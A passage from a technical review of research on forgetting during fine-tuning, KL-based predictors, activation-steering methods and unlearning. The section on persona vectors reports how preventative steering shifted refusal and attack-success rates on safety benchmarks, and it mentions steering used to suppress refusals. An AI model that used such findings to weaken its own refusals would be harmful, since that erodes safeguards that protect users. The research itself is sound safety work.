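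On-policy data isn't enough to prevent forgetting either. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied SDPO, which trains a model on its own outputs but takes the target for each token from a teacher, a copy of the model that also sees a solution or feedback. They trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56.4% in mathematics and GRPO 44.7%. By the end, SDPO had fallen to 34.4% in mathematics and 9.9% in tool use, where the untrained model had scored 48.9%. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category.

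Wang and colleagues prove that SDPO's target has at least as much reverse KL from the base model as the closest policy with the same success rate. The excess is the sum of the per-token divergences between the teacher and that closest policy, averaged over responses. It arises because a teacher that has seen one worked solution favors that solution's steps and formatting, even where other answers would succeed equally often. This result supports the KL explanation and limits the simpler claim that on-policy training prevents forgetting.

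### Tests on other language models

Chen and colleagues tested the law directly by measuring forward KL and forgetting in two small models, each trained on three tasks with three methods. The correlation across the 18 results was 0.52, which means a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. That is far below the 71% in the original language-model experiments, though those fitted a curve.

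In all six combinations of model and task, GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest performance drop on other tasks. But KL was a poor predictor of which of the two supervised methods would forget more. One trained on the model's own answers and the other on a larger model's answers, and the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six combinations.

KL also did not predict forgetting consistently across tasks. A Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 after supervised training on its own MMLU answers and lost 14 points on other tasks. After GRPO training on arithmetic puzzles, the same model had a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points. KL values this large are presumably summed over whole responses, so differences in response length may explain part of the mismatch. A KL limit chosen on one task could still be far too strict or far too loose on another.

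Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) ran a harder test in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They fine-tuned chat models on raw documents, either invented news reports or biomedical articles, then correlated the average KL per token on the training text with the loss of instruction-following and mathematical skill.

| Model and skill | News | Biomedical |
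|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +0.22 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | +0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | +0.51 | −0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | +0.50 | −0.40 |

A negative number means that models with more KL forgot less. But each correlation rests on only six models, and none is close to the value of about 0.81, in either direction, needed for statistical significance with six points. Training on the biomedical articles also caused less forgetting, so there was less variation to predict. The study doesn't refute the law, but it gives no reason to trust it for document training. It also averages KL over text written by other people, whereas the original law concerns the model's responses to a task.

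### When the old and new tasks are far apart

Forgetting happens on old tasks, so it is strange that a measurement on the new task should predict it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that it does so only when the two are similar. They prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

B · √(H·K/2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and K is the average forward KL per token on the old task's prompts. The formula makes old-task KL a safe quantity to limit, but it is too loose to predict much. For responses of up to 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 5 points takes a K of 0.000005 nats.

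Their experiments used models that handle both images and text, and five tasks from recently released datasets, chosen partly because the base model did badly on them. When they trained the models on one task after another, GRPO no longer looked immune to forgetting. The table shows the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each task right after training on it, and on all five tasks at the end of the sequence.

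| Method | Right after training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, their method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

CPO restricts the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It learned about as much as GSPO but lost 2.4 points, while GSPO lost 14.1. CPO also had much lower KL on prompts from those earlier tasks.

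Luo and colleagues describe RL's Razor as partly attributing low forgetting to the KL penalty, but the main runs in that work had no penalty. Their results also conflict with the law less than their title suggests. Under the law, forgetting grows with KL, and reaching high accuracy on an unfamiliar task requires a large KL by any method. On a navigation task, the model started at 3% accuracy under one prompt format, which puts the closest perfect solution 3.5 nats away. Comparing the new-task KL of CPO and GSPO would test the law directly. If the two methods have similar KL, the law fails, because they cause such different amounts of forgetting.

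Chen and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show how the distance between tasks could affect forgetting. They represented old and new behavior as two bell curves. When the trained model had a separate peak for each, a reinforcement-learning objective could move the new peak and leave the old one almost unchanged. But when the new task was far enough from the starting peak, even reinforcement learning caused forgetting.

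Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked out the mathematics of this picture. Let β be the share of its probability that the model gives to old behavior. If old and new behavior don't overlap, the loss from supervised training on new data alone contains the term

ln( 1/(1 − β) ),

which is smallest when β is zero. Training therefore removes the old behavior even if the model already represents both perfectly. Mixing in a fraction λ of old data moves the best β to λ. Reinforcement learning keeps the old behavior in this model, but only because its target explicitly includes it. A reward that mentions only the new task may have no such target.

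The analysis doesn't test any predictor, but the same picture suggests why forward KL from the base model might predict forgetting better than reverse KL. Suppose the old behavior starts with 75% of the probability. If training cuts this to 1%, forward KL is 2.9 nats and reverse KL is 1.3. If training cuts it to 0.01%, forward KL rises to 6.3 but reverse KL only to 1.4, so reverse KL hardly reflects how completely the model has dropped the old behavior. Both KLs are calculated over old and new behavior together, so measuring KL on new prompts alone could still miss the loss.

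### Why weight size fails in one test and works in another

The spectral norm of the weight change predicted forgetting with an R² of only 0.58 in the digit experiment. Xie and Alanwar, however, found that a threshold based on an adapter's largest singular value tracked the strength at which a language model's perplexity rose. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments varied different things.

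The size of an update can predict forgetting well when one adapter is scaled up or down, but badly when training algorithms are compared, because scaling keeps the update's direction and changing the algorithm does not. Suppose the damage equals the squared length of an update times the model's sensitivity in that direction, and that sensitivity is 1 for update A and 10 for update B. At lengths of 1, 2 and 3, A does 1, 4 and 9 units of damage, and B does 10, 40 and 90. Length predicts damage perfectly for either update alone but badly for the two together, since B does more damage at length 1 than A does at length 3.

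Wang and colleagues found that the size of the weight change only partly predicted forgetting. When they halved SDPO's mathematics update, accuracy on a graduate-level science test recovered from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the 62.9% before training. SDPO also changed the weights more than GRPO and caused more forgetting, but the SDPO variant whose weights drifted furthest was not the one that collapsed most severely. Luo and colleagues restricted the same number of weights as CPO does, but chose them at random. Final accuracy was 56.2%, practically the same as with no restriction.

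KL accounts for some of this because it measures the effect of a weight change on the outputs. For small updates, Luo and colleagues approximate it as

KL ≈ ½ · Σ F_k · Δ_k²,

where Δ_k is the change in weight k and F_k, its Fisher information, is the sensitivity of the outputs to that weight. This raises a puzzle, because the digit experiment included a weight measure of nearly this form, with sensitivities taken from the old task, and its R² was also only 0.58. The approximation holds only near the starting point and ignores interactions between weights, so large updates may have broken it.

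The spectral threshold is therefore useful for deciding how far to scale an existing update, but not for choosing between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The evidence better supports using KL for that choice, at least when both methods train on the same task.

### Predictions before training

KL on the new task can be measured only once training has begun, so a developer can use it as a signal to stop but not to predict whether a planned run is safe. The next table lists when each measurement becomes available.

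| Measurement | Earliest use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skills gained in earlier post-training | Before training | Correlation with later losses of 0.56 to 0.98 |
| Probes of a reference run | Before repeat runs | Identified some facts that survived every repeat |
| Spectral threshold | Tolerance before training, adapter strength afterward | Tracks damage as one adapter is scaled |
| KL on the new task | During training | R² of 0.71 in one study, correlation of 0.52 in another |
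| KL on old tasks | During training, if old prompts exist | Bounds the loss, but loosely |

The first row comes from Padmanabhan and colleagues, who noticed that fine-tuning on documents mostly damaged skills the models had acquired late. When Llama's developers turned the pretrained model into a chat model, its instruction-following score rose from 15.6% to 85.3%. Fine-tuning on the news reports then lowered it to 68.1%. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the score rose only from 46.0% to 50.6% in the first stage and fell to 49.0% in the second. Across seven tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth.

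Both quantities include the chat model's own score, so noise in that score inflates the correlation. Gains are as large as 70 points, so the noise can't explain much of the correlation. The method needs only an earlier version of the model and a set of tests. It predicts which skills are most at risk but doesn't set a limit on the training.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to predict whether a model would forget individual facts. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tracked up to 64 protected facts at a time. A fact's margin is the log probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong one, so the model forgets the fact when the margin drops below zero. They did one reference run, nudged the weights at several points along it, and replayed the remaining steps to see how each margin changed.

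From these probes they could predict the effect of further nudges almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but all five of their preregistered predictions about forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked, so accuracy close to the starting point was little guide to what happened that far away.

They then settled for an upper limit on the chance of forgetting:

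exp( −(a − R)² / (2·(V + c·(a − R)/3)) ).

Here a is the fact's smallest margin along the reference run, minus a small safety allowance. R is an upper bound on how much the fact's sensitivity to nudges changes during the run, V is the estimated variance caused by the random order of the training examples, and c is the largest possible effect of one step. With invented values of a = 1, R = 0.4, V = 0.05 and c = 0.02, the limit is 3.6%. Setting R to zero gives 0.015%, which is far too optimistic if the sensitivity does change.

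Without R, the formula put 81% of the eligible facts below a 5% limit, but the limit failed in 14 of 112 test conditions. The full formula held in all 112. It certified only 24% of the facts, but none of those were forgotten in 34,256 checks. The proof covers a linear approximation of the margin, so the evidence that the formula works on the models themselves is experimental.

The probes also take as much compute as about 38 training runs of 40 steps each, so they make sense only for an update that a company will repeat many times. The experiments used plain gradient descent. Under Adam, which most developers use, the responses stopped scaling with the size of the nudge after about ten steps.

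### Forgetting that reverses

Researchers judge all these predictors against the drop in performance at a chosen moment, and that drop may not last. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on two groups of fictional biographies and then on new people whose answers resembled those of only one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, then partly returned as training on the new people continued, even though the old biographies never reappeared. It then slowly declined again and did not recover.

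The early collapse came from a shift that moved all the old facts' internal representations in the same direction. The shift hid the facts without erasing them, and subtracting it eliminated the collapse. The later decline came from accumulated changes specific to each fact.

A quantity that only rises during training can't follow an outcome that falls, recovers and falls again. If KL on the new facts kept growing throughout such a run, the same level of recall would occur at several different KL values. How well KL appeared to predict forgetting would then depend on when the experimenter stopped training. This could explain some of the scatter in the language-model results, though nobody has checked.

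### An experiment that would settle it

The existing studies each vary one or two factors and define KL differently. A decisive experiment would vary the training method, the distance between old and new tasks, and the size of the update together. Researchers could train several language models with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and SDPO on new tasks that range from similar to the old ones to completely unfamiliar. They would save frequent checkpoints and also scale each finished update up and down.

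At every checkpoint, the researchers would record the weight measures and the KL on new prompts, old prompts and general text, both per token and per response. They would test the old skills twice, the second time after brief retraining on a few old examples, to distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. About 30 models per setting would be enough to reliably detect a correlation of 0.5, compared with the six that Padmanabhan and colleagues had. They should fit each predictor on some methods and tasks and test it on others.

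The most informative comparison would be between models with equal KL on the new task but different KL on the old ones. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right, these models should forget roughly the same amount, but if Luo and colleagues are right, those with higher KL on the old tasks should forget more. The second result seems more likely when the tasks have little in common.

A language-model version of the oracle labels would add a test of cause and effect. Researchers would collect many correct answers to each prompt, then train one model on answers to which the base model assigns high probability and another on answers to which it assigns low probability. The task, algorithm and accuracy of the training data would be the same, so any difference in forgetting would come from how far the answers move each model from the base model.

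## Whether the size or the direction of a push does the damage

When researchers compared weight updates that pointed in different directions, the length of an update was a poor guide to how much the model forgot. Steering raises the same problem, because a cap on the length of a push is the same in every direction. If some directions do far more damage than others, the cap will block harmless pushes and allow harmful ones.

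### From a push to a KL divergence

The effect of direction is easiest to calculate for a push u added just before the last matrix, W. The push changes the tokens' raw scores by δ = Wu, and the reverse KL for the next token is exactly

KL = (average of δ under the changed probabilities) − ln(average of e^δ under the base probabilities).

For a small push, the first term is close to the average of δ under the base probabilities plus its variance. The second is close to the same average plus half the variance. Subtracting them leaves

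KL ≈ ½ · Var(δ) = ½ · uᵀFu.

F is the Fisher information matrix, Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where p is the list of base probabilities. Entesari and colleagues derive this formula. It has the same half-variance form as the rise in cross-entropy in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model. The table applies the formula to base probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Change in scores | Length | Half the variance | Exact KL |
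|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.173 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.122, −0.122) | 0.173 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| (0.122, −0.122, 0) | 0.173 | 0.0048 | 0.0045 |
| (−0.122, 0.122, 0) | 0.173 | 0.0048 | 0.0052 |
| (1.22, −1.22, 0) | 1.73 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| (−1.22, 1.22, 0) | 1.73 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The first four changes have nearly the same length, but the damage they do ranges from zero to about 0.005 nats. Changes to unlikely tokens do little damage because those tokens carry little weight in the variance. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but usually only a few are plausible next, so only a small minority of directions do much damage.

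The approximation fails in the last two rows. It assigns equal damage to a push and its opposite, but at this size, lowering the top token's score does three times as much damage as raising it. Raising the score makes the model nearly certain, so the variance shrinks along the way, whereas lowering it takes the model through a more even split of probability between tokens, where the variance is larger.

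Entesari and colleagues prove that the approximation's error is at most the cube of the length of the score change. For a length of 0.173, that limit is 0.005 nats, which is as large as the estimate, although the actual errors in the table are below 0.0004. Over a whole response, an early push also changes the text that later tokens follow. Entesari and colleagues show that the approximation still gives nearly the right gradient for small pushes and a fixed response length, but they don't show this for large pushes.

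### A penalty on the expensive directions

The paper's method, MISVO, uses this quantity as a penalty. While the model answers a prompt, MISVO searches at each token position for a separate push that raises a reward. It estimates F once, from the first batch of unsteered answers. MISVO had the highest average reward, or tied for it, in six of seven combinations of model and task.

The more relevant experiment compared different penalties using 100 prompts and a model with 1.2 billion parameters. AISP, in the last row, is a competing method that searches with random perturbations. The KL figures are totals over responses generated by the base model. If KL depended only on the squared length of the push, the last column would be constant.

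| Penalty | Reward | Length of push | KL | KL per 10,000 units of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 | 4.1 |
| None | 9.31 | 475 | 162 | 7.2 |
| KL estimated from samples | 8.49 | 459 | 120 | 5.7 |
| Squared length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 304 | 0.4 |

Length is a bad way to compare these methods. AISP's push was nearly eight times as long as MISVO's. If KL grew with the square of length, AISP's KL would be 60 times as high, but it was only about six times as high. This may be partly because KL stops growing with the square of length for large pushes.

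The table is weaker evidence for MISVO's own penalty. MISVO and the plain length penalty ended with almost the same KL per unit of squared length, so the table doesn't show that MISVO found directions that add less KL for the same length. Entesari and colleagues also ran each penalty at only one weight, and a weaker length penalty would have allowed a longer push and probably a higher reward. The three highest rewards are hard to tell apart because each average has a standard error of about 0.3.

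### Finding the cheapest direction

Most experimenters steer at earlier layers, where a push passes through the rest of the network before it reaches W. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to those layers. The formula becomes ½·uᵀGu, where G = JᵀHJ. H is the Fisher matrix for the final activation, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes at the steered layer alter the final activation.

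They then look for the smallest push, as measured by G, that changes the concept's score by a fixed amount. If q is the direction in which the score rises fastest, this push points along G⁻¹q, whereas a method that treats all directions alike would push along q.

Suppose pushing in either of two directions raises the concept's score equally, but a push in the second direction does nine times as much damage as an equally long push in the first. To raise the score by 1, the plain method pushes by (0.5, 0.5), which does ½·(0.25 + 9 × 0.25) = 1.25 units of damage. The least damaging push that raises the score by 1 is (0.9, 0.1), which does 0.45. This push has a length of 0.91, compared with 0.71 for the plain method's push, so a length limit of 0.8 would rule it out and allow the more damaging one.

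Wang and colleagues tested three grammatical changes, such as turning "run" into "runs". In each case, they adjusted the strength of each method until the concept had the same probability, then measured the KL divergence among all the other tokens. The table gives the median ratio of the rival's KL to FishBack's.

| Rival | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FishBack with all directions treated alike | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
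| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Best of the rivals in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The first row isolates the benefit of knowing which directions do more damage, since nothing else differs. FishBack did better in 70% to 87% of those cases. The results varied widely, and on Llama the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.90 to 5.13. The results for the two larger models also leave out the deepest layers tested. In addition, a verb ending is a much simpler target than honesty or tone.

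*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for the last layer, called dual steering, that remains exact for large changes. Each token has a vector, which is a row of W. Dual steering adds the concept's vector to the probability-weighted average of the token vectors, then finds the activation that produces the new average. For small changes, this amounts to multiplying the concept's vector by H⁻¹, as in FishBack.

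Park and colleagues prove that dual steering reaches a given concept score with the smallest possible forward KL. It also disturbs unrelated tokens the least if changing the concept only moves probability within pairs such as "father" and "mother". In one example, a Gemma model continued a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Ordinary steering toward third-person verbs put a lot of probability on the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains".

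### Damage measured inside the network

A different approach defines damage by changes to the activations themselves. COAST, the method of Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, starts from the idea that features other than the target should move as little as possible. If h is the original activation, x the steered one and f the direction of some other feature, then that feature changes by fᵀ(x − h). Averaging the squared change over features gives

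damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h).

Nobody can list all the features, so Nguyen and colleagues take Σ to be the second-moment matrix of the activations, the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. Moving along a direction in which ordinary activations have large components therefore counts as more damaging. COAST looks for the least damaging activation that has the original length and a chosen alignment to the target. If Σ weighted every direction equally, the solution would be to rotate h straight toward the target.

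This choice of Σ is open to question. The network might tolerate changes well in directions where activations normally vary a lot, and be damaged by changes in unusual directions. Unlike G, Σ also contains no information about how later layers respond.

The accuracy results show little benefit from the weighting. Averaged over a range of strengths and six benchmarks, COAST's accuracy differed from plain rotation's by −0.25 to +0.33 points on four models. With 100 questions per benchmark, differences this small are probably noise. COAST also took only one short optimization step away from plain rotation, so the experiment barely tested the idea.

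COAST had up to 20% higher accuracy than ordinary addition at the same rate of successful steering. But plain rotation performed about as well as COAST, so the weighting can't explain most of that advantage. Part of the advantage might come from COAST and plain rotation setting a separate target for each token, based on how strongly that token already aligned with the feature, while addition pushed every token equally. Nguyen and colleagues also tried only whole-number coefficients for addition, from −10 to 10, so they may have missed its best setting.

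Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation below −0.9 between the damage formula and accuracy on each of the six benchmarks. All the points come from one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steered by addition or COAST at different strengths. The correlation therefore comes largely from varying the strength, and any measure that rises with strength would have a similar correlation with accuracy. For example, if accuracy fell in exact proportion to the square of the coefficient, the coefficient itself would still have a correlation of −0.97 with accuracy over the values 1 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the correlation for the length of the push alone, so it is unclear whether their formula predicts accuracy any better than length does. Testing that would require comparing pushes of equal length in different directions.

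### Rotation and addition

Rotation is appealing because it avoids having to match the coefficient to the size of the activations. *Angular Steering* (2025) argues that direction is what matters, since transformers repeatedly rescale activations to a standard size. If the length stays fixed, adding a vector and removing a feature are both rotations, and removal rotates the activation to 90 degrees from the feature.

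In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this argument on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. On one sentiment test with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 92.5% with the full activation, 92.4% with its direction alone and 53.4% with its length alone. The other models and concepts showed the same pattern, so these concepts do seem to be encoded almost entirely in the activation's direction.

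Activations pointing in exactly the same direction did different amounts of damage depending on their length. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations until their cosine with the steering vector reached a target, then either kept the original length or increased it by 20%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is given as a multiple of its unsteered value, and the task score is the change in percentage points on the steered concept.

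| Target cosine | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task score, same length | Task score, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the activation nearly halved the perplexity compared with keeping its length, while shortening it by 10% raised perplexity to 262.5 times normal. The shortened version did the most damage even though it involved the smallest push. For an activation that starts at right angles to the steering vector, the push is 72% of the activation's original length in the shortened version, 76% with the length kept and 85% in the lengthened version. A cap on the size of the push would therefore have favored the most damaging version.

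Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that rotating an activation toward a concept weakens the other information it carries. At a cosine of 0.7 and constant length, the part of the activation unrelated to the concept shrinks to 71% of its former size. Ordinary addition leaves that part intact and increases the total length by 40%. When they adjusted the coefficient for each token so that addition reached the same cosine as rotation, addition harmed perplexity and MMLU accuracy much less. With a single coefficient for all tokens, however, restoring the original length after addition made little difference.

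These gains are largest where steering has already failed. At a perplexity 83.5 times higher than normal, the model is unusable and its task score is lower than at a cosine of 0.3. At 0.3, the model gets most of the available benefit and the choice of length hardly matters. With the length kept, lowering the target cosine from 0.7 to 0.3 cut perplexity by a factor of almost 90, while lengthening the activation changed it by a factor of less than 2. If the strength is well tuned, choosing between rotation and addition makes little difference.

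One of their smaller experiments comes close to the test that COAST needed. They kept the length and the cosine with the concept fixed, but tilted the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Tilts toward random directions raised perplexity by 15% to 21%, while equal tilts toward the directions in which activations vary most raised it by 32% to 43%. Pushes with the same tilt have equal length, so the difference must come from direction.

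This supports COAST's assumption that disturbing heavily used directions does more damage. The evidence comes from only two test settings for each kind of tilt, all at one layer per model. The difference is about twofold, similar to FishBack's results and somewhat larger than the gap on two of the three models in Xie and Alanwar's equal-norm test of LoRA layers.

### What knowing the direction is worth

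FishBack gives the best estimate of how much a direction-aware push improves on a well-tuned coefficient, because its experiments always compared pushes that changed the concept by the same amount. Pushes that treated all directions alike produced 1.3 to 2.5 times as much unwanted KL as direction-aware ones. For small pushes, the concept change grows linearly with the size of the push and the KL grows quadratically, so at equal KL the direction-aware push could change the concept by about 14% more on GPT-2 Small, 34% more on Llama and 57% more on Qwen.

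That is a real but moderate improvement, and as with COAST, it may not show up in benchmarks. The experiments tuned the rival methods' strength for each prompt, which ordinary users don't do, so a fixed coefficient might do worse than these figures suggest. But the experiments also judged FishBack by the kind of KL it minimizes, so its advantage may be smaller on other measures of damage.

Varying the strength over time can bring a similar gain. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which write all parts of a text at once and refine them over many steps. In one model, half of the topic signal had emerged after 2% of the steps, while half of the sentiment signal took 23%. By the same arithmetic, the best strength at each step is proportional to the concept's sensitivity at that step divided by the damage done there by a push of a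 given size. If pushes of the same size do equal damage at two steps, but the concept is three times as responsive at one of them, pushing three times as hard there gives 12% more change than equal pushes that do the same total damage.

The extra computation can be substantial. FishBack needs a few hundred partial runs of an 8-billion-parameter model for each case. On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt and 10.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 24 seconds and 3.7 gigabytes for picking the best of 256 unsteered answers. COAST, however, slowed generation by only 1% to 4%.

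It takes less work to keep an ordinary steering vector and limit the KL it causes instead of its length. This accounts for how much the vector's direction changes the model's outputs, but it doesn't find a better direction. The experimenter can again use the square law to estimate a coefficient, but still has to measure the KL at that strength.

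## Which tests reveal the damage

Developers usually adjust a limit on how hard to push until some test shows an acceptable amount of damage, so the limit protects only what that test measures. For example, the early case for preventative steering relied mainly on MMLU scores, but a later audit found large changes in which requests the steered models refused.

### Persona vectors and preventative steering

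A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as malice, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. A model answers questions with instructions to show the trait, then with instructions to avoid it, and a judge model filters out answers that don't comply. The two sets of answers then give a difference-of-means vector.

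One way to suppress a trait such as malice is to subtract its vector while the finished model runs. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. This can prevent the trait because training changes the weights only as much as needed to fit the examples. Suppose the examples fit best when activations have a component of 3 along the trait's direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 3. If the added vector contributes 2, the total is already 3, so training doesn't push the weights in that direction. If it contributes 4, the total is 5, and training pushes the weights' own contribution down to −1.

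Grant and colleagues saw this reversal when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on malicious answers. At the start of training, the examples pushed activations toward malice, and adding the vector reversed that push. It also lowered the trait score after training from 91.9 to 37.5 out of 100. The reversal can't be the whole mechanism, though, because the model still became malicious when they deleted the push along the trait's direction without adding a vector.

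The early evidence on side effects comes from Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught the same Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. They then steered just hard enough to bring hallucination back to its original level. Steering at run time cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the model's MMLU score, while preventative steering kept accuracy at 79% and left the MMLU score intact. The score also barely changed when they used preventative steering with harmless medical data, though they noted that MMLU was their only measure of performance there.

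The drop from 93% to 79% didn't show up on MMLU because it affected what the model was learning, not what it already knew. Grant and colleagues found a larger loss of this kind. They rewrote the malicious training answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still have picked up. Its output was 99.4% uppercase without steering and 50.8% with preventative steering at a coefficient of 2. Stronger steering blocked nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals.

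### An audit of refusals

Tang and colleagues tested whether preventative steering also affects safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination. During training they added the matching persona vector at coefficients from 0 to 3. They then ran MMLU, a coherence judge and three safety benchmarks. The main safety benchmark, HarmBench, measures the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with.

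Within each coefficient sweep, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. For the hallucination vector, attack success fell by 39 to 85 points.

| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, coefficient 3 | Hallucination score, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

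Most of the fall in refusals came at coefficients up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96% on every model. The vector therefore changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination, the trait it was supposed to prevent.

The drop in successful attacks is welcome but was unintended, and MMLU and coherence scores didn't reveal it. It may also mostly reverse damage from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data without steering left Llama with an attack success rate of 61%, compared with 8% after the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data itself seems to have weakened refusals. The audit gives no attack success rates for the original chat models, so it can't show whether the steered models ended up safer than they were before training.

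For sycophancy, the measured effect of steering on safety depended on the benchmark. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench's attack success rate was 48% before and after steering. The score on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful answers, fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that steering made no difference, made the model safer or made it less safe, depending on the test. On Llama, HarmBench's rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%.

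Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the audit gives no confidence intervals. With 300 test requests, for example, a rise from 8.2% to 11.9% would be only about 1.5 standard errors, so the Llama disagreement could be chance. The hallucination result is much more reliable, because the drops are large and appear on all three models. Its exact shape is less certain, because Llama's attack success rate reached a low of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and then rose again, which could be a real reversal or variation between runs.

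Steering toward unrelated or even helpful behaviors can also weaken refusals, although *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that removing part of the steering vector reduces this effect.

### Side effects that reasoning tests don't show

Behaviors other than refusal can also shift while capability scores stay level. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) used five methods to steer three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, with the aim of reducing hallucination, reducing bias or suppressing refusals. It measured unintended changes across 18 datasets. Its summary figure is the square root of the average squared change, so it counts improvements as well as losses.

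Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviors, such as sycophancy and unnecessarily prolonging a conversation, and in moral and political judgments. These changed by more than 10% on Llama and by about 5% on the other two models. Steering against hallucination shifted political views in opposite directions on different models.

Siu and colleagues had already discarded any setting with an average KL above 0.1 on the next token after ordinary instructions. This limit helped, since removing it often more than doubled the side effects. But like a KL penalty, it depends on which prompts are chosen, and ordinary instructions contain few moral dilemmas or political questions.

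### Damage is worst near the target

Unlearning experiments show more clearly where damage falls. Unlearning trains a model to lose specified knowledge, called the forget set, while keeping everything else. Because the target is known, researchers can measure how damage changes with distance from it.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. For each set, they ran three unlearning algorithms on a Llama model and a Qwen model. With gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set, Llama's perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.80 times on other passages about the same subject, and 2.42 times on other subjects. The order was the same in all six combinations of model and algorithm. Gradient ascent was by far the most destructive, and the other two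 algorithms raised perplexity on the forgotten passages to at most 1.65 times its original value.

Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages to check that the perplexity increases reflected lost knowledge. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 on passages about the same subject and 2.9 on passages about other subjects. This supports the finding that the forgotten passages were damaged more than the rest, but the 0.7-point gap between the same subject and other subjects is weak evidence that damage declines further with distance from the target.

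General benchmarks can miss this pattern. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 versions of unlearning methods that remove facts about particular people from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. MMLU was 63.3% before unlearning and between 62.7% and 63.6% afterward. On questions about neighboring knowledge, the score fell from 87.6 to between 61.4 and 81.4. The model with the lowest neighboring score still scored 63.3% on MMLU, the same as the original model.

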